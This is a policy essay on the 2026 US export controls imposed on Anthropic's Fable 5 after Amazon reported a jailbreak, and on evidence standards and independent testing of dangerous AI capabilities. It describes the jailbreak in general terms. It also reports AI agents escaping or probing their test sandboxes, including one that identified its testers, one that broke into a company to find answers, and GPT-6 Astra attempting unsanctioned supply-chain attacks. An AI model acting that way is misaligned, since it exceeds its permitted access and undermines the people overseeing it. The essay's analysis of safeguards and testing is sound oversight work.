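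The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found and how Anthropic had responded. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details.

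Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. An administration official disagreed in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying other models were not national security threats because none exceeded the bar that Mythos had set.

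According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), the White House asked the National Security Agency to review Amazon's finding, and the agency agreed that users could get past the safeguards. But Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so it was not a neutral reviewer. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He added that no other department had needed to approve it.

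Dozens of security professionals, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models could all do what had alarmed the White House. Their requests included public rule-making, time for companies to fix problems, and restrictions no wider than safety requires, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026).

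Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, an expert on disclosing software flaws, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had, and that Anthropic had given her the copy. The letter is therefore good evidence of what older models could do, which its signatories knew from daily use, but weak evidence of what Amazon had found. Moussouris thought the behaviour the report described was ordinary defensive work. GeekWire quotes Andrew Morris, who founded the security firm GreyNoise, as saying that the information Fable 5 gave was "still a long way from dangerous".

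### The missing comparison

On 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic published a fuller comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had identified the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

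Anthropic wanted this result, but the models it used are available to others, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The test was also quick enough that Anthropic had made a first comparison with GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June, which suggests that government testers could have made one before the letter went out. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers had also given their tasks to an Opus model, so the report may already have contained part of the comparison.

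The comparison shows that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak could do no more. Officials reasonably feared that Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its filters, and that a gap that lets harmless output through might also let dangerous output through. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could not search a whole operating-system kernel for flaws, and that Amazon did not say it could. Anthropic added that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Both statements are relevant, but neither is a test of how far this jailbreak went.

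Such a test would need tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other public models can't. Suppose that, out of 40 hard tasks, Mythos 5 solves 20 and the best rival solves 2. If Fable 5 with the jailbreak solves 2 or 3, the jailbreak gives attackers almost nothing they don't already have. If it solves 18, the safeguards have failed. Amazon's tasks could not separate these two cases because every model could do them.

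CAISI tested the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original version and a new one were "extraordinarily strong". A published result with the number and kind of attempts would be much better evidence than Anthropic's summary of a government test. If the summary is accurate, it weakens the case for the original order, because the verdict covers the safeguards in place on 12 June.

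The new version adds a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about techniques not yet discovered. The filter therefore addressed Amazon's example but not the officials' wider fear.

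The settlement left open how dangerous the jailbreak had been, and neither side had to accept the other's account. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

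Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. SecurityBrief UK reports that it runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The scale has four measures: how many kinds of attack a jailbreak works for, how much effort an attacker needs, how easily someone could discover it, and how far it takes the user beyond tools already available, including weaker models. If officials had used such a scale in June, they would have had to make that last comparison, which was missing. The drawback is that the companies are writing the scale that governments would use to judge them.

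### What a claimant should have to provide

Officials could ask for the same eight things from anyone who brings them a claim about a dangerous capability, including developers, their rivals, security firms and other parts of the government. They should ask for the same evidence when the claim is reassuring. The table applies the list to Amazon's report, as far as public accounts describe it.

| What to provide | Why officials need it | Amazon's report |
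|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether safeguards were on | Versions with the same name can differ | Public Fable 5, safeguards on |
| Task and scoring rules | "Found a flaw" can mean a hint or a working attack | Flaws in at least four programs, one exploit demonstration |
| Amount of human help | People may have done the hardest part | Several manual steps |
| Computing budget | It shows who could afford to do the same | Not public |
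| Number of attempts, with an interval | A single success says little about reliability | Not public |
| Results for other models, and for people without AI | They show what this model adds | An Opus model; Anthropic tested rivals' models |
| Full records, for a trusted checker | They reveal errors and cheating | Anthropic and Moussouris had copies |
| The claimant's interests | They suggest which errors to look for | Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic |

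Amazon's warning was more credible because it put Amazon's own investment in Anthropic at risk, but that does not strengthen the conclusions officials drew from the warning.

Developers should provide results both with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a proposal from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for this and finds that companies report inconsistently. It says Alibaba gave only basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. The argument in June was about the difference between the two sets of results.

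Some records are too dangerous to publish, because a full transcript of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it. A claimant can share these records with a checker in confidence, and the checker can publish its result and describe the evidence it examined. In June the obvious checker was CAISI, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. A second opinion from Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, would have been harder for Anthropic and its supporters to dismiss.

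Claimants can provide most of this evidence with almost no extra work, because anyone who has run a test already knows the version, the budget and the number of attempts, but comparisons take more work. If officials have only a day, they should ask for the version, the task and one comparison with the best model that attackers can already use. They can ask for the rest when they later decide whether to keep the restriction.

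### Two existing standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar list as a reporting standard for the chemical and biological tests that developers describe in their model reports. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. The criteria cover the model version tested, the scoring, the elicitation, the spread of results over repeated runs and how people perform on the same test. McCaslin and colleagues developed the standard because published reports often contain too little for outsiders to judge the quality of a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later used the standard to assess three reports from spring 2025.

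STREAM also asks developers to explain what result would have changed their conclusion. Policymakers should require this explanation because it gives critics something to test when a developer says it "cannot rule out" a danger. If the developer specifies that result before the trial, it also can't change the criterion after seeing the scores.

A developer could meet all 28 criteria of a reporting standard and still report a false result because its answer key was faulty. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses this by committing companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect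 in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them, including by recalling a model.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions from the outside check. A company can skip it if no suitably qualified evaluator is available, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which is risky when tests are saturated, as they were for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A company could in good faith use such scores to avoid an outside test that would have revealed a large difference between the models. The exemption would be safer if it counted only tests on which the better models still fail a good share of the tasks.

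STREAM lists what developers should disclose about their evaluations, and the Code specifies who must check them. Neither would have covered the events of June, because both apply to developers' own evaluations. Amazon did not have to describe its methods in a standard form, and the Commerce Department did not have to compare Fable 5 with other models.

### When a claim justifies a restriction

Even a well-documented claim doesn't tell a government what to do. A simple rule is to restrict a model when

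*p* × *H* × *r* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *H* is the expected harm if it is true and nobody acts, *r* is the share of that harm the restriction would avert, and *C* is the cost of the restriction. Suppose *H* is $10 billion, *r* is 50% and *C* is $1 billion. If the claim is true, the restriction averts $5 billion of harm, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 20%.

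The comparison with other models matters because it determines *r*. If attackers can switch to another model that is just as useful, the restriction averts very little harm. With *r* at 5% in the same example, the restriction would cost $1 billion and avert at most $500 million in harm, so it would not be justified even if the claim were certain to be true.

This helps to explain why the two sides in June were arguing about different claims. Everyone agreed that Amazon's researchers had obtained output from Fable 5 that its filters should have blocked, so *p* was close to 100% for that narrow claim. But *r* was close to zero, because at least eight other models could produce the same exploit demonstration. The broader claim was that the jailbreak opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5. No freely available model had those abilities in June, so a restriction might have averted a good deal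 of harm if the claim was true. The government needed strong evidence for the broader claim but, as far as the public can tell, had it only for the narrow one.

One other report might have changed the calculation. Nolan cites a Semafor story that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company. Real use by a hostile group would be a reason to expect more harm and to act faster, but it would not raise *r* if the group could have got the same help from GPT-5.5.

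The harm a restriction does is also easy to underestimate, because defenders lose the model too. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire of Georgia Tech argues that weakening the defences of foreign banks also harms the United States, because attackers can enter American systems through a partner abroad. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey expects such orders to drive customers towards Chinese models. If he is right, each new restriction would do more damage than the last and prevent less harm as Chinese models improved.

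The share of harm that a restriction averts can fall quickly. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, a restriction on Mythos Preview that had made sense in April might have barely improved security while hindering defenders as much as before. An order should lapse on a set date unless officials repeat the comparison and find that the order still averts harm.

### When to wait for a test

Officials will often be unsure whether a claim is true, and a test can help. Suppose they think a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and a test would confirm 90% of true claims but also 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true and 700 false.

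- The test confirms 270 of the true claims and 140 of the false ones. After a pass, the claim is 270 ÷ 410 = 66% likely to be true.
- It fails to confirm 30 of the true claims and 560 of the false ones. After a failure, the claim is 30 ÷ 590 = 5% likely to be true.

How much a failed replication should lower confidence in a claim depends heavily on the quality of the test. If weak elicitation meant that the test confirmed only 40% of true claims, a failed replication would lower the probability that the claim is true from 30% to just 24%, and officials would be seriously mistaken to treat it as a refutation.

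A test is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. In the example above, a restriction is worthwhile when the claim is more than 20% likely to be true. The claim would be 66% likely after a pass and 5% likely after a failure, so the result would determine whether to restrict the model. If the threshold were 2% because the possible harm was enormous, officials should restrict the model even after a failure, and if it were 80%, they should not restrict it even after a pass.

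Delay also has a downside, which depends on how fast the harm would arrive. The next table compares the average net benefit of three policies, using the same figures and a two-week test, and assuming that harm and cost both accumulate evenly over the period and that the test itself costs nothing.

| Policy | Harm spread over a year | Harm spread over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict for the whole period without testing | $500 million | $500 million |
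| Leave the model available, then restrict if the test confirms the claim | $904 million | $470 million |
| Restrict during the test, then lift the restriction if the test fails | $923 million | $720 million |

If the harm builds up over a year, waiting two weeks adds little harm, and the test nearly doubles the benefit by preventing needless restrictions. If all the harm happens within four weeks, waiting is slightly worse than never testing. A temporary restriction does best in both columns because the claim's starting probability is above the 20% threshold. If that probability were 10%, officials should leave the model available during testing.

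The government did roughly this in June, when it restricted the models, investigated, and then lifted the order. That sequence was reasonable for an urgent and uncertain claim. But officials skipped a comparison that would have taken hours and could have shown that their evidence did not support even a two-week restriction. They also chose a form of order that denied the models to American defenders as well as foreign attackers.

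The calculation assumes that officials can act later if they need to, but they can't once a developer has published a model's parameters. Before such a release, it makes sense for officials to ask for a delay on weaker evidence, because a two-week postponement does little harm compared with a mistaken release that can't be undone. The joint test of Kimi K3 was completed in less than two weeks.

None of these figures will be known precisely in practice, and *H* is usually the least certain. The rule is still useful because people applying it have to say which figure they disagree about. Resolving a dispute about *r* requires tests of other models, while resolving one about *p* requires a better test of this one.

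### How much evidence to demand first

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that AI policy should reflect scientific understanding instead of hype. It also argues that policy should produce more evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

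In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) value evidence but warn that a very high standard for it leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that AI regulation should first make companies disclose the information needed to study the risks, and they propose 15 goals for doing so.

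Both papers want rules that generate evidence, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. Their disagreement about what to do in the meantime is harder to resolve. Someone who insists on near-certainty sets the threshold for *p* close to 100% whatever the stakes. If a restriction would avert $50 billion of harm and cost $1 billion, a government that refused to act on a 30% probability would give up an expected net benefit of $14 billion. Casper and colleagues are right that requiring near-certainty is a bad policy for severe risks, particularly when the companies that would face the rules hold most of the evidence.

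But a low standard is also dangerous, because anyone free to imagine a large enough harm can justify almost any order. If a claimed harm would be $10 trillion and a restriction would avert half of it, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the claim is true would justify spending up to $5 billion. An official who disliked a company could always find such a claim. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, thought the June order looked like payback for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export limits on AI may be justified, also questioned the motive and asked for "clear rules and consistent standards" (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). If the evidence had been published, outsiders could have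 judged it whatever the motive.

Policymakers should require more evidence for measures that are more burdensome or harder to reverse. A plausible concern should be enough for a government to ask a developer for its test records, because that takes little effort and helps to settle the question. A short pause should require at least a quick comparison with other models. To keep a widely used model off the market for months, officials should have to satisfy the whole checklist and let someone outside the government examine the result.

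Anthropic has since proposed a much higher standard of proof. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part of the draft, on overriding state laws.

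A court hearing would have exposed the weakness of the June order, because the government would have had to produce its evidence and Anthropic could have answered with results from other models. But requiring harm to be "imminent" would make it hard to act on some serious risks. A model that made it somewhat easier for novices to produce a pathogen might cause no harm for years, and then a great deal. A court could find the claim probably true and the harm catastrophic, and still have to let the model stay on sale. The government would also struggle to meet the standard with the evidence outsiders usually have, since the strongest tests need access that only the developer can grant. Such a strict standard would be easier to defend if the same law gave government testers that access before a model's release.

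## Who can check a claim, and how fast

Officials who want evidence before restricting a model need someone who can produce it in time. Outsiders tested Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's hacking skill within a week. They took about nine months to publish a large laboratory trial relevant to the company's 2025 warning about biology, and nobody has independently confirmed its account of the GTG-1002 campaign. Some claims are harder to test, but much also depends on who has access, money and the freedom to publish.

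### The bodies that do the checking

Britain's AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to computing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, and says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's figure seems to be higher because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan.

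Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or act on a finding, so both rely on voluntary agreements. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards.

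Both institutes have staff who know the industry well. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives AISI political influence that CAISI lacks. Transformer points out that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is only a rough guide to the institutes' skill, since developers decide what goes into those reports.

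AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill could become a problem. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Developers might hesitate to lend AISI their models if its findings could lead to a ban.

CAISI faces more direct political pressure. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar report from The Information, in which a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear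 that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. (The administration has also renamed the centre CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its title.)

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, has far more experience of real hacking than either institute but publishes very little. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had most of these powers only since August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have published a test of a leading model yet.

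Private groups fill some of the gaps. METR studies autonomy and reviews company records, Epoch AI mostly combines other people's results, and SecureBio specialises in biology. Irregular and XBOW are businesses that test models for developers or at their invitation. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage, works on standards for auditing AI companies and doesn't test models itself.

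| Body | Access to unreleased models | Power over developers | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | By agreement | None | Results and methods, but few tasks |
| CAISI | By agreement | None | Recently, reports on Chinese models |
| NSA | By agreement | Can label a model, but not block it | No results |
| EU AI Office | Can demand it for models on the EU market | Fines and recalls | No model tests so far |
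| METR | Negotiated for each review | None | Reports, sometimes heavily redacted |
| Epoch AI | Rare | None | Data and methods |
| SecureBio | Mostly public models in its published studies | None | Research papers |
| Irregular, XBOW | By contract or invitation | None | Selected results |

No organisation in the table combines guaranteed access, independence from developers and a habit of publishing. The AI Office formally comes closest, but AISI has the best record.

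### How long checks have taken

| Claim or release | Outside check | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws showcased for Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | AISLE's test of other models | Within 2 days |
| Mythos Preview's cyber skill, 7 April 2026 | AISI's own tests | About 6 days |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Joint test by AISI and CAISI | 7 days |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | CAISI's assessment | 22 days to complete |
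| Mythos Preview's lead over rivals, 7 April 2026 | Epoch AI's synthesis | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's pace of research, August 2026 | METR's review | About 3 months |
| Self-copying models, December 2024 | AISI's RepliBench | About 4 months |
| AI behind 80% of ransomware attacks, April 2025 | Critics read the cited advisories | More than 6 months |
| Thousands of zero-days, 7 April 2026 | Maintainers' patches | Nearly 7 months, and incomplete |
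| Opus 4's possible help with weapons, May 2025 | Active Site's laboratory trial | About 9 months |
| GTG-1002 campaign, November 2025 | None | More than a year so far |

AISLE's check was the quickest and one of the narrowest. AISLE could publish almost at once because it needed only public code and models, not access to Mythos Preview. Its result still shaped opinion, partly because there was little else to cite that week.

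A long delay doesn't always mean a check was difficult, as the ransomware claim shows. But Active Site's trial took a long time because the work itself was slow, and it tested a range of models, not just Opus 4.

Delays in checking matter more when models improve quickly. METR estimates that the length of software tasks the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a check that took nine months would appear when the best models could handle tasks almost six times as long (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). Biology skills may not improve at the same rate, but a regulator who received Active Site's result in February 2026 was reading about models from the previous summer.

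### What sets the pace

Early access saves the most time when the evaluator is otherwise ready to test. AISI could report on Mythos Preview within a week because it had already built its cyber ranges and, by March, had run seven other models through two of them. For Kimi K3, AISI had the ranges but only limited access to the model, and it planned to run its usual set of tests once Moonshot AI published the parameters.

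Building a test from scratch takes much longer. AISI had to write 86 tasks for RepliBench, and METR needed a new set of long tasks before it could measure the models of late 2026. Epoch AI could use existing tests but had to wait for other organisations to run them.

The cost of computing is a smaller obstacle for governments than for academics. Running Mythos Preview three times on each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, at $204 a run, would cost about $25,000. That is trivial for AISI but a large part of many university grants, which helps explain why developers run academics' benchmarks for them. AISI's free tool, optstop, stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved computing on tests whose estimates are still uncertain.

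Work done by people is the hardest part of a check to speed up. Active Site gave 153 volunteers up to 39 sessions of four hours each, or nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total. A larger budget could have paid for more benches, but it could not have made the cells grow faster.

Writing up the results took six months, longer than the experiments. Because Active Site had fixed its main measure in advance, it could probably have released that result within a month and the detailed analysis later. That would have cut the delay from nine months to about four. METR published about a week after its team finished work at Anthropic, though with heavy redactions.

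### The executive order of 2 June

The US government responded to the problem of access with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies until 1 August to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

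The order also asked the agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that version hours before he was due to sign it, and David Sacks said the shorter period let companies comply without delaying releases.

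Thirty days is enough for the kind of cyber test that AISI completed in six days, if the tests already exist. It is far too short for a biology trial like Active Site's, which needed eight weeks in the laboratory alone. The order's testing provisions don't cover biology anyway, and they cover autonomy only where it contributes to hacking.

The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, but companies may feel some pressure to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, points out that developers can decline the program but not the NSA's classification.

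Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish the framework, which a White House official said was complete by the deadline. Officials showed it to selected companies in early August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies that have to follow it are working largely from memory.

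The public's information comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026) says that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either term. Reviewers must keep the models in high-security storage and log everyone who uses them. Officials from several parts of the government review the models and have encouraged companies to submit them in near-final form. Near-final submissions should reduce the confusion over checkpoints that affected comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

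The framework excludes open models, whose release nobody can reverse. It couldn't have done much about Chinese ones anyway, because it relies on companies that want the US government's approval, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains. But it also excludes American open models, whose developers might have cooperated. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

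### Did officials tell CAISI to stop publishing?

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reported instruction (Budd, 2026). The letter shows the report worried a member of the president's party, but it isn't separate evidence that the report was true.

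CAISI afterwards published assessments of two Chinese models. Its joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI appeared on 23 July, and it also released an assessment of GLM-5.2 that it had completed on 8 July. But in November the Associated Press described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and said that in August Congress had begun asking why.

The most likely explanation is that the pause was real but applied mainly to American models. No public document confirms this, and the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. If this explanation is right, readers will see the government's findings when a Chinese model lags or lacks safeguards, but not when an American model does something alarming.

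CAISI still publishes on methods. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced draft guidance on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and asked for comments by 22 February. Scale AI, a CAISI partner, has also published DualChem, a test designed to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership*, 2026). Better methods help everyone, but policymakers also need test results to know what this month's models can do.

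### Secret tests and public ones

There are good reasons to keep test questions secret. A model can't memorize answers that nobody has published, so a classified test avoids the doubt about memorization raised by GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The NSA may also want to test models on attacks that it can't safely describe.

Those reasons don't justify hiding the programme's rules. Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide "how the program works". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the public and much of the industry don't know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. A columnist at Semafor compares this secrecy unfavourably with drug approval and car safety tests, but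 suspects the government doesn't yet have much of a method to disclose.

The main danger of secret testing is that mistakes go uncorrected. Outsiders found the false alarms in AISLE's study and the faulty tasks in CyberGym because they could examine the work. The NSA's tests will presumably contain similar errors, and a company that receives the wrong label may never see the evidence, because the order requires officials to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

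Secrecy can also slow a check. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider whether their staff have the necessary security clearances, and a tester without clearance can't be called in at short notice.

AISI already combines the two approaches by keeping most of its tasks private but publishing success rates, the number of attempts and the computing budget. The NSA could publish the same figures without revealing any tasks. A few security-cleared outsiders or an allied government could check results that would themselves help an attacker.

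### How the break-ins changed testing

The accidents of summer 2026 affected the testers as much as the developers. AISI had a warning before then. In April it reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it runs models, had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet in the tests that led to its own incident. Afterwards, it began building network controls that restrict when a model can reach the internet, along with live monitoring to block harmful actions before they reach outside systems. On 1 October it published an update on its changes and the remaining work. It has also studied similar behaviour in simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than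 earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI and Irregular agreed to write a white paper on containing models during tests. Poor communication was part of the problem. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the internet-connected tests would run. Agreeing in writing on which addresses a model may contact and who is watching would take almost no effort.

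Closing the internet connection may make a model seem less capable than it is, because real attackers can download tools and look up manuals. But it also stops the model from looking up the answers, or breaking into another company to find them, as one of OpenAI's agents did. A simulated internet with copies of common websites is a reasonable compromise, though expensive to build. Live monitoring also needs staff at all hours, which AISI can afford more easily than a university group can.

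Outsiders learned about these accidents only because the organisations chose to disclose them. The White House framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release, according to Axios. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public.

### Proposals for faster checking

Standing access agreements are the quickest improvement, because AISI and CAISI already have the staff and tests to use them. The main cost is a permanent team. AISI's £66 million a year pays for a broad programme. In Congress, a bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, about 14 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. But a company that dislikes the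 results can let a voluntary agreement lapse, and more money wouldn't protect CAISI from the White House.

Legal protection for outside researchers would stop companies from suing or banning people who test public models in good faith and report what they find, and it would cost the government almost nothing. The June order moves slightly in the other direction, since it directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally and doesn't mention good-faith research. However, protection would have made little difference to the Mythos Preview dispute, because the critics didn't have the model.

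Licensed auditors could examine what a company keeps private. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license them and the largest developers would have to hire one, but a developer could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to companies.

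The last of those features matters most. Suppose that each of three auditors has a 30% chance of approving a model that should fail, and that their errors are independent. A company that can try all three and publish the best result would get an approval 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a company that must accept an assigned auditor. The proposal's weakness is that joining is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join.

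Governments can also share tests. AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later, well before their work on Kimi K3. In 2026 AISI also signed a cooperation agreement with Australia and issued a joint statement with Germany. Sharing takes little beyond staff time and makes it harder for one government to hide an unwelcome result. But if every country uses the same test, they will all repeat its mistakes, so it would be better to share the model and let each institute add some of its own tasks. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can count as trusted partners under the American framework.

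These measures would help most with cyber claims, where outsiders are already fairly quick.

### Why biology and autonomy remain slow

A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of Active Site's low success rate would need about 500 volunteers. If each spent 156 hours in the laboratory, as Active Site planned, they would spend 78,000 hours in total. Paying them an assumed $25 an hour would cost almost $2 million, excluding equipment and supervisors. That is a fifth of CAISI's regular annual budget.

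Researchers could shorten the wait by keeping a laboratory, an approved protocol and a pool of volunteers ready before a new model arrives. They could also run the internet-only group continuously, so that each new model needed only one new group. They would then have to watch for changes in the volunteers and in what the internet offers. Even with these steps, a result would take two months or more. For a decision that can't wait, officials would have to rely on written tests and treat them as a warning rather than a measurement of what novices can do.

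Britain is putting new money into the subject. HM Treasury announced a package of AI measures on 24 October (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources, about three times AISI's annual budget, to a new biosecurity laboratory. If the laboratory tests those companies' models, it will need terms that stop either company from withdrawing support after a bad result.

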